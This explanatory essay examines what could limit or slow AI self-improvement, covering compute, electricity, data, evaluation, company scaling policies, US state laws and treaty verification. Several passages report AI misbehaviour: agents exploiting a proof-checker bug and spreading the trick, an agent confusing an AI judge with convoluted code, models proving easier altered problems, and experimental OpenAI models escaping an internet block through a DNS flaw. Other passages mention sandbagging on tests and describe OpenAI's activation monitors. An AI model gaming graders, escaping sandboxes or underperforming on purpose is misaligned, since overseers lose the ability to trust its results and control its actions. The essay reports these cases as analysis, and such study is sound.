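Electricity is a similar constraint. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the total would be 28 gigawatts, though newer chips do more work for the same power. If computing power tripled every year, as it did in 2025, while the energy needed for each operation fell by a third annually, electricity use would double every year. After three years it would reach 224 gigawatts, nearly half of average US electricity consumption. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, so growth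 at that rate would be hard to sustain. Efficient software eases the problem, because halving the computation needed for a task also halves the electricity.

The AI industry may run out of money to expand computing power before it runs out of sites for power stations. It now spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI hardware. If annual spending started at $500 billion and kept growing at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year, it would reach almost $20 trillion in four years, about a sixth of current world output. Investors could hardly pay for that unless AI had already made the economy much larger. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit computing power.

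These limits slow the chip and revenue loops and make it harder to escape a shortage of computing power for experiments, but none of them stops a software loop strong enough to run on existing chips. They also make past trends a less reliable guide, because algorithms have so far improved while the supply of chips was growing rapidly. If that growth slows before AI can do most of the research, the software loop would start under worse conditions than any AI company has yet faced.

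### Experiments in the physical world

Outside software, many experiments take as long as the process they study. A trial of five-year survival takes five years, and a company can't know whether its customers will renew an annual contract until the year is up. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them spent on trials. If AI did all the other work instantly, the drug would still take six years. Running a hundred trials at once would produce more drugs but wouldn't make any one trial finish sooner.

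In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it works. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around electric motors. Genewein and colleagues regard this as a real possibility for AGI. In that case, its effects might be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone.

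The argument is persuasive as a forecast for medicine or manufacturing, but much weaker as an objection to the software loop. An AI company runs its experiments on computers and can put a successful change straight into its next model, without having to persuade hospitals or rebuild factories. Slow adoption still affects the loop indirectly, because AI companies will earn less and buy fewer chips if customers take decades to find uses for better AI.

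AI could therefore improve very quickly at some things and slowly at others. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones the wider economy needs, and think it possible that only the narrow ones will accelerate. A system could become superhuman at designing AI and still be unable to determine which of two drugs is safer, because nobody has collected the data.

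The best argument against a cap from physical experiments is that AI can sometimes predict their results. AlphaFold predicts in minutes the shapes of proteins that might each have taken a laboratory months or years to determine. But it learned from shapes that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades. A capable AI might skip many experiments where such data exist. For a new kind of drug, somebody would first have to collect the data by testing it in people, which can go only as fast as their bodies respond.

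This also affects when a system would count as superintelligent, because DeepMind's test requires it to beat the experts in perhaps a tenth of the time. If a task is mostly waiting for a biological result, a more intelligent system can't finish it that fast unless it can predict the result. Physical experiments therefore don't prevent AI from rapidly improving its own software, but they could delay the last part of the path to superintelligence, even if the software loop had gone as far as its chips allowed.

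## Would data, evaluation or human judgement hold it back?

Even with plenty of chips, a model needs data to learn from, and its developers need a way to tell which changes improved it. People still supply much of both. They wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and they choose the problems and decide which results to trust. If AI can't take over these jobs, the speed of the self-improvement loop will be limited by how fast people can do them.

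### Running out of text

Language models' need for text is growing faster than people can write it. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Images, audio and video may last longer, but eventually people won't be able to produce those fast enough either.

The obvious substitute is text written by models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that repeatedly training models on their own output can make them worse, partly because rare information disappears. Suppose 1% of the documents on some subject mention a certain fact, and the next model learns only from 100 documents written by the current one. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case the next model can't learn the fact or pass it on. But a company can prevent this by keeping its human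 text and adding the model-written text to it.

It can also choose which output to keep, as DeepMind did when it trained AlphaZero on the results of its searches. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to overtake pretraining as the biggest use of computing power. There is also little sign so far that gains from pretraining have stalled, because the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since February 2026, at least on the company's own code.

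Selection works only if the check is good enough. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers. The table shows what share of accepted answers are correct, depending on how often the model is right and how often the checker accepts a wrong answer.

| Model's success rate | Checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 0.1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
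| 0.1% | 2% | 49% |

A checker that works well on easy problems can therefore let many mistakes into the training data when the problems get hard, and a model needs hard problems to improve. This fits the survey finding, mentioned earlier, that such training works in code and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Much of the data shortage comes from a lack of reliable checks.

### Scores that AI can fool

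A company needs a score to tell which of a thousand changes to keep, and if the score is faulty, the company may keep the changes that exploit the fault. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

Faulty scores are common. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of automatic graders for AI agents. In the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In DeepSWE, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks still gave full marks to the reference solution after the auditors removed part of it. In MCP-Atlas, the AI model used as a judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given the same answer again. The auditors counted a fault only after triggering it on the real grader, so they may have missed others.

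A rare fault in a grader becomes important when a company uses that grader to train a model, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. *Gaia2* (2026) rewarded an agent according to an AI judge's verdicts. On some search tasks, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which confused the judge into accepting them. Mathematics has this problem too. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that models sometimes altered the problem slightly, for example by adding an assumption. They then proved the easier version, and every step of such a proof can be correct.

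*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Davide Paglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of cheating spreading through a group of AI agents. According to Genewein and colleagues, the agents were at a simulated conference where they had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. When honest attempts began to fail, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap the problem for a trivial one. Other agents quickly learned of the trick and used it on other unsolved problems.

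Several agents objected without being told to. They pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the conference organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. That is plausible when other agents recognise a trick as cheating, but these powers wouldn't help with a fault that no agent notices, or if the cheats persuaded the objectors to join them.

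The best reply to the evaluation problem is that people can repair faulty tests, and AI helps them find the faults. An AI agent did part of the *Veritas* audit, and in *Gaia2*, adding a single check on style stopped the agent's trick. If repairs keep up with cheating, the cheating slows the loop but doesn't stop it.

But someone has to recognise a wrong answer before they can repair the test that accepted it. This is hard for an informal proof of an open problem, since nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. In the system described in *Viva La Vida* (2026), AI judges made mistakes about such proofs, and their verdicts contaminated the memory the agents used in later attempts. General intelligence above the human level is even harder to score. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows how to build a practical test for it. A company could instead measure whether its AI makes scientific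 discoveries, but these are rare, so each round of the loop would take longer.

### Can AI form new concepts?

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, has proposed a deeper limit called the abstraction barrier. People formed concepts such as force by observing the world and testing their ideas against it, but today's models learn mainly from words and equations that already express those concepts. Lerchner hypothesizes that models can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones from raw data. If so, a model might be faster and better informed than any person and still be unable to go beyond human concepts.

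Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model could work out general relativity without calculus or electromagnetism to build on. They are probably right, but no single person with the same texts could have done it either. It took centuries of experiments and work by many scientists, so the example doesn't show that machines lack an ability that individual people have.

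Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that a physical process counts as computation only because a conscious being interprets its states as symbols, so computation alone can't produce consciousness. He accepts that a machine can simulate conscious behaviour without having any experience, and the self-improvement loop needs only the behaviour. If a machine without experience produced a useful new concept, engineers could use it to build a better model. So even if Lerchner is right, machines' lack of consciousness might not hold back self-improvement.

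The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and holds that certain points, called zeros, all lie on a single line. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to try to prove it. The model didn't succeed, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

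In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. He says he was combining two ideas from a simpler problem, one of which was already new, and found the right setting in which to apply them. By his account, Claude then moved far ahead. For example, it suggested using a very long chain of theta lifts, an existing tool in number theory, to do what a different tool does in an older proof of a related result.

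So AI can have original ideas, at least in mathematics. This is consistent with Lerchner's hypothesis, which allows AI to recombine human concepts such as theta lifts and the older proof. But the new proof may also contain a new concept that nobody has noticed. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. But a program can confirm a proof without explaining it. Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, said the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics.

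A fairer test would check whether AI can develop a concept it hasn't learned from people. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes a proposed AlphaZero Test, which would give a system a famous conjecture but no existing theory to work with. By that standard, OpenAI's September proof about fluid flow doesn't count, because it extended human theory.

*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) reports a smaller test of whether AI could use data about polyhedra to arrive at homology, a way of describing the holes in a shape. Commercial models did poorly as of March 2026. The paper's own system, which was given only linear algebra, did better on a similar task. This suggests that how researchers set up a system matters, and that computation itself may not be the obstacle. But people already knew about homology, and they chose the data in which to look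 for it.

*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a cleaner experiment, in which AI systems would learn only the mathematics known before a certain date and then develop their own. Researchers would have to train them from scratch, because telling an existing model to forget later mathematics doesn't remove what it has learned.

Even if the barrier is real, it may not affect much of AI research. Anthropic points out that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that researchers spend most of the time in between scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. However, Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains they could explain to the switch to transformers. AI might therefore speed up the work between big ideas, then run short of improvements until people find the next one. Genewein and colleagues add that many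 fast copies of human-level systems could together go far beyond AGI, even if none of them could form a new concept.

### Choosing what to try

Researchers need judgement even when they don't need new concepts. They have to decide which problem matters, which result to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that people were still better than Claude at these things.

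To compare Claude's research judgement with that of its own researchers, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which the researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken what turned out to be a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Suggestions from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's were judged better 64% of the time.

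The test used only moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Assuming that rate holds for Mythos Preview, over two-thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be bad for the model to win more than half of all comparisons. The 20% slightly understates the models' judgement, though, because a suggestion exactly as good as the researcher's wouldn't count as a win.

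The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score but still uncertain. With 129 moments, the margin of error on the 64% is about eight points either way. The judge was also a Claude model, and AI judges are known to favour their own output.

In April 2026, Anthropic also gave Claude agents a whole research project, which was to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. It measured progress by the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

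The agents designed every experiment themselves, which takes some judgement. But if the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours. People also chose the problem and how to score it, so the agents didn't have to decide what was worth studying or what would count as success. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, perhaps because they had fitted their methods too closely to the test. But methods that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale for other reasons.

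Anthropic argues that research would speed up a great deal even if Claude never developed good judgement, because people could spend most of their time setting directions while Claude did the rest. If setting directions were 5% of the work, the need for human judgement would limit research to 20 times its current speed, even if everything else took no time.

That calculation leaves out the time people spend checking the results. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of AI agents work on five areas of mathematics and physical science. Within weeks, the agents produced so much that the two researchers estimate a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific errors in the part they checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its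 output. If checking came to another 5% of the original work, the ceiling in the example would fall from 20 times to 10.

AI can do some of the checking. Anthropic found that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs. But people still have to decide how far to trust the reviewer.

### Is AI research easy to check?

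Mathematics suits AI unusually well. In *Math 2.0*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives three reasons: people agree on what counts as a correct proof, the work needs no physical experiments, and models can learn from a huge digital literature. Tao contrasts this with AI's performance on tasks that are subjective, need contact with the real world or have little data.

AI research has the second of these advantages, since almost all of its experiments run on computers. Some of its tasks are easier to check than others.

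| Task | How to tell whether it worked | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | A program checks every step | The statement may not be the intended one |
| Speeding up code | Time it and test the output | The tests may miss an error |
| Improving pretraining | Measure the loss on unseen text | Large runs are slow, and a lower loss may not mean a more useful model |
| Making an agent more capable | Run it on a benchmark | The grader may be faulty or the tasks too easy |
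| Choosing a research direction | Wait for results | It can take years, and nobody sees what the alternatives would have achieved |
| Showing that a new model is safe | Test it, inspect it and watch how it behaves in use | It may recognise the tests, and the worst failures may be rare |

AI has improved fastest on tasks whose results can be checked quickly and clearly. In one Anthropic test, AI models try to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The 52-fold gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast.

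Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. A Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, so this figure is less reliable than a timing test.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Most day-to-day AI research produces something measurable, such as faster code, a lower loss or a higher score, but few of these measurements are as conclusive as a proof check. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a long proof that seemed correct until an attempt to write it in Lean exposed a gap. AI researchers have no comparable way to tell whether a promising training method will fail at full scale. They have to run it, and even then a better benchmark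 score may come from a flaw in the benchmark.

An AI company can also put a faster algorithm into its next model without knowing why it works, so the self-improvement loop can run for some time on results that merely test well. By contrast, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that mathematics aims at understanding, and that people who lack it can't tell what they need to find out next. Understanding becomes more important to an AI company when a method stops working, or when the company has to decide whether its new model is safe.

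Evaluation is therefore likely to slow some parts of the loop more than others. AI can make rapid progress on the parts of its own development that can be scored reliably, while people remain responsible for choosing directions and judging safety. If a company simply lets the loop run, its models may become more capable faster than anyone can show that they are safe.

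## Could companies or governments slow it on purpose?

A company can choose to slow the loop. The leading AI companies have rules for what to do when AI begins to speed up their own research, and in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of its training. Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence. But few of these measures directly limit the pace of research.

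### What the companies' own rules require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a threshold for automated AI research, which the company can cross in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which must meet three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help.
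- Automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

The doubling refers to the pace of progress, not to researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

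In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its definition of dramatic acceleration to exclude steady or slowing progress, even if progress would be far slower without AI. AI could therefore take over much of the company's research without meeting the threshold if ideas got harder to find at the same time.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of an Anthropic securities filing. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

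Counting expectations makes sense because test scores only show a faster pace after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts, because the company didn't name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence.

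Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' goals, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry but won't commit to meeting it alone. Under that standard, each developer should be able to argue convincingly that even states can't steal its models, that not even its chief executive could misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

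Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a model that crosses the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are safe, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

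It is also unclear whether the promises apply yet. They depend on a particular model crossing the threshold, and a day before the filing Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The table compares the Critical level with the other companies' tests for a faster pace. Google DeepMind's test is from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

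| Company | Pace that crosses the threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the pace without significant AI help, observed or expected | More logging, security work and outside review |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Tighter security and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

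A superhuman AI research scientist would also meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's rule is the only one of the three that clearly requires a halt, but its test for pace comes very late. In Anthropic's example, five times the normal pace would make effective compute about 59,000 times as large in a year. If OpenAI took three months to confirm such a pace, it would make 15 months of normal progress in that time. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

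All three companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A company can also rewrite rules that become inconvenient, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its pledge to pause.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused because of early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while it tested its safeguards on smaller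 runs.

The company used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and extend its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are supposed to stop the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

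These measures weren't enough. In September, experimental models got round the internet block through a flaw in the handling of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI then suspended training of its advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Its frontier models now train without internet access, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes a further safeguard that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Somebody or something still has to notice the problem before the order is given.

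The pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its most valuable work without a law or treaty. But together they lasted only about 25 days, so OpenAI would have lost only about 7% of a year even if all research had stopped, and smaller training runs continued during the first pause. OpenAI paused both times because of security problems rather than the speed of progress, and resumed when it thought it had fixed those problems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause, arguing that its own safeguards already prevented such behaviour.

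The monitoring may slow research for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it covers. If every part of research needed 20% more computing power, Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would be about 8% slower. The real effect is smaller, because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything.

OpenAI also wants to require a documented safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run can continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares these arguments to the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but says they can't yet be as rigorous for AI. If the company sticks to this, a run would stop by default when nobody can justify continuing it, instead of going on until something goes wrong.

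Companies could also restrict what their released models do for other people's AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have long barred customers from using their models' output to build competing models. These terms protect the companies' lead but don't restrict their own research, where the feedback is probably strongest.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked only for the ability to slow down, which made it easier for people with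 different views to sign, and The Decoder points out that they don't agree among themselves.

Amodei went further on 12 September, in an essay published days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety. He wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. He also asked for independent auditors and global cooperation. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, all agreed that the pace should be slower.

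Such agreement didn't commit anyone to a particular pace. Two months later, Anthropic released a new flagship model and told investors that it expected progress at double the old rate. Amodei was asking everyone to slow down, not Anthropic alone, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy. But agreement won't change anything unless somebody writes down a limit that others can check.

### Eight kinds of brake

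Laws and agreements could limit the loop at different points. The table describes eight kinds of brake, some in place and others only proposed.

| Brake | What somebody has to measure | Who checks | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company threshold | The pace of the company's own progress | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | Change the definition or the baseline |
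| Disclosure law | Whether the developer publishes its safety plans and reports incidents | State officials, and auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Write an undemanding plan |
| Ban on superintelligence | Whether a system has forbidden abilities | A government department | Hide abilities or dispute the definition |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | How much AI contributes to building better AI | Undecided | Have a person formally approve each step |
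| Compute threshold | Operations used to train a model | Usually the developer reports them | Use better algorithms or several smaller runs |
| Speed limit | Progress per year, or time between model generations | Auditors with access to unreleased models | Use new models for research before declaring them |
| Capability cap | Scores on agreed tests | Undecided | Score badly on purpose, or add abilities after the test |
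| Treaty | Where chips are and what they are doing | Inspectors from other countries | Hide chips, or do research that needs few of them |

In the United States, only the state disclosure laws currently bind companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. The trade publication The Paypers reports that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

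These laws don't set a maximum speed. A developer could comply with them by publishing a plan for rapid recursive self-improvement, following it and reporting its accidents. The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The laws could still help a slowdown indirectly, because regulators can't respond to an acceleration that nobody reports. To do so, they need to cover models a company uses only internally, since a model can speed up research long before its release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the laws of California and the European Union, covers such models only in some cases.

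The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would stop much more. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress hasn't passed it. The magazine Reason objects that it would criminalise AI that already exists. A ban on finished superintelligence alone would come too late, but a ban that also covers systems showing warning signs is likely to outlaw some useful ones.

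In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. Such a ban would target the feedback loop directly. But AI systems already write most of Anthropic's code, so banning all AI help in building better AI would stop ordinary work at every major company. If the law prohibited only full automation, a company could comply by employing one person to approve whatever the AI proposed. A workable law would probably have to set more specific limits, such as how many AI agents may work on training methods or how long they may do so without human review of the results.

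### Why 10²⁶ operations is the wrong line

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate the total before training begins, and outsiders can estimate it from how many chips were used and how long they ran. By contrast, developers can test a model's dangerous abilities only once it has them.

The weakness is that the same amount of computation can produce a more capable model every year. The table uses the two earlier estimates of algorithmic progress to show how much computation a developer would need to match a model that first took 10²⁶ operations.

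| Years later | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After a year, the same capability is well below the threshold. By Kaplan's figures, most of the 2026 Claude models are below it too, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's largest models may still make it a frontier developer under the law, but a rule that applied to each model separately would not cover much of its best work.

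A threshold for single training runs also doesn't cover the research that leads to them. A company that can perform 10²⁵ operations a day can perform 3.65 × 10²⁷ in a year, over 36 times the threshold. It could use all of them to run 365,000 experiments of 10²² operations each, none of which would count under the law. A software intelligence explosion could advance far through such experiments.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but it would eventually cover university projects and small companies. They could instead apply the rules to any company that uses more than a certain amount of computing power for AI research in a year, however it divides that among models. Companies would find this rule harder to evade by splitting up runs, and small developers would still be exempt. But companies would have to record the computing power they use for research separately from what they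 use to serve customers, and few outsiders could check those records at present.

### Limits on speed and on capability

A speed limit could cap how much a company's models may gain on an agreed index each year. METR's work at Anthropic shows that this would be hard to enforce, because estimates of the current speed-up range from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. A company that exceeded its limit by half could plausibly attribute the excess to measurement error.

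Regulators could more easily set a minimum time between generations. By Ord's theorem, the length of each round determines whether growth can run away, and a compulsory delay would act directly on that length. Suppose five doublings of capability would take 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and about 0.4 months, just under a year in total. If each new model had to pass a three-month review before helping with research, they would take about 27 months. The review would make the first round 50% longer and the last about nine times as long.

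The rule would need to apply before a company uses a model internally, not just before selling it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* already treats internal use as a separate stage, with its own tests and monitoring. A company could still improve the tools around an approved model without training a new one. Regulators would also have to decide when a series of small updates amounts to a new generation.

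OpenAI has instead proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, in a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be or what would count as passing.

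OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and is calculated from the model's loss. It is attractive as a common measure because it is hard to inflate by training a model specifically for the test. But it can miss gains from reinforcement learning, such as those between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so a cap based mainly on perplexity would push companies towards that kind of training. Tests of practical ability would detect these gains, unless a developer or the model itself had a reason to do badly on the tests.

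Like a limit at human level, a cap would also have to cover the number of copies.

### How inspectors could check a treaty

If one country imposes any of these limits, companies elsewhere can continue. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

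In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a detailed draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Countries would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could see it.

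The draft treaty sets the limit for clusters so low that anybody who wanted to break the main limit in a reasonable time would need a cluster that the treaty covers. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, whereas 1,000 would need a month.

Chips are the easiest part to check. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave and track them to their buyers. Chips already sold are harder to find. If the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s and a register misses 1% of them, the unregistered 200,000 could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks.

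**Data centres** give a second chance to catch them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 200,000 chips in one place would use 280 megawatts, as much as a small city. A site like that needs a large grid connection or its own power station, and satellites can see its cooling equipment. The owner could spread the chips across a hundred ordinary buildings, but training would be slower because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Better methods for training across distant sites would weaken this check, so MIRI's draft would also restrict research on those methods.

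**Training runs** are harder to check because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing, and companies won't want to reveal their code. Yonadav Shavit proposed one solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip regularly records a fingerprint of the numbers it is working on, and the developer keeps a full record of the training run. Inspectors pick short stretches at random, repeat them on computers they trust and compare the results. If 1% of the record is false, checking 300 random stretches has a 95% chance of exposing it.

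This can prove that a declared run was reported accurately, but not that no other run took place, so it only works together with a good register of chips. Reinforcement learning makes verification harder still, because a model being trained this way spends most of its time producing attempts at problems, which looks a lot like answering customers' questions.

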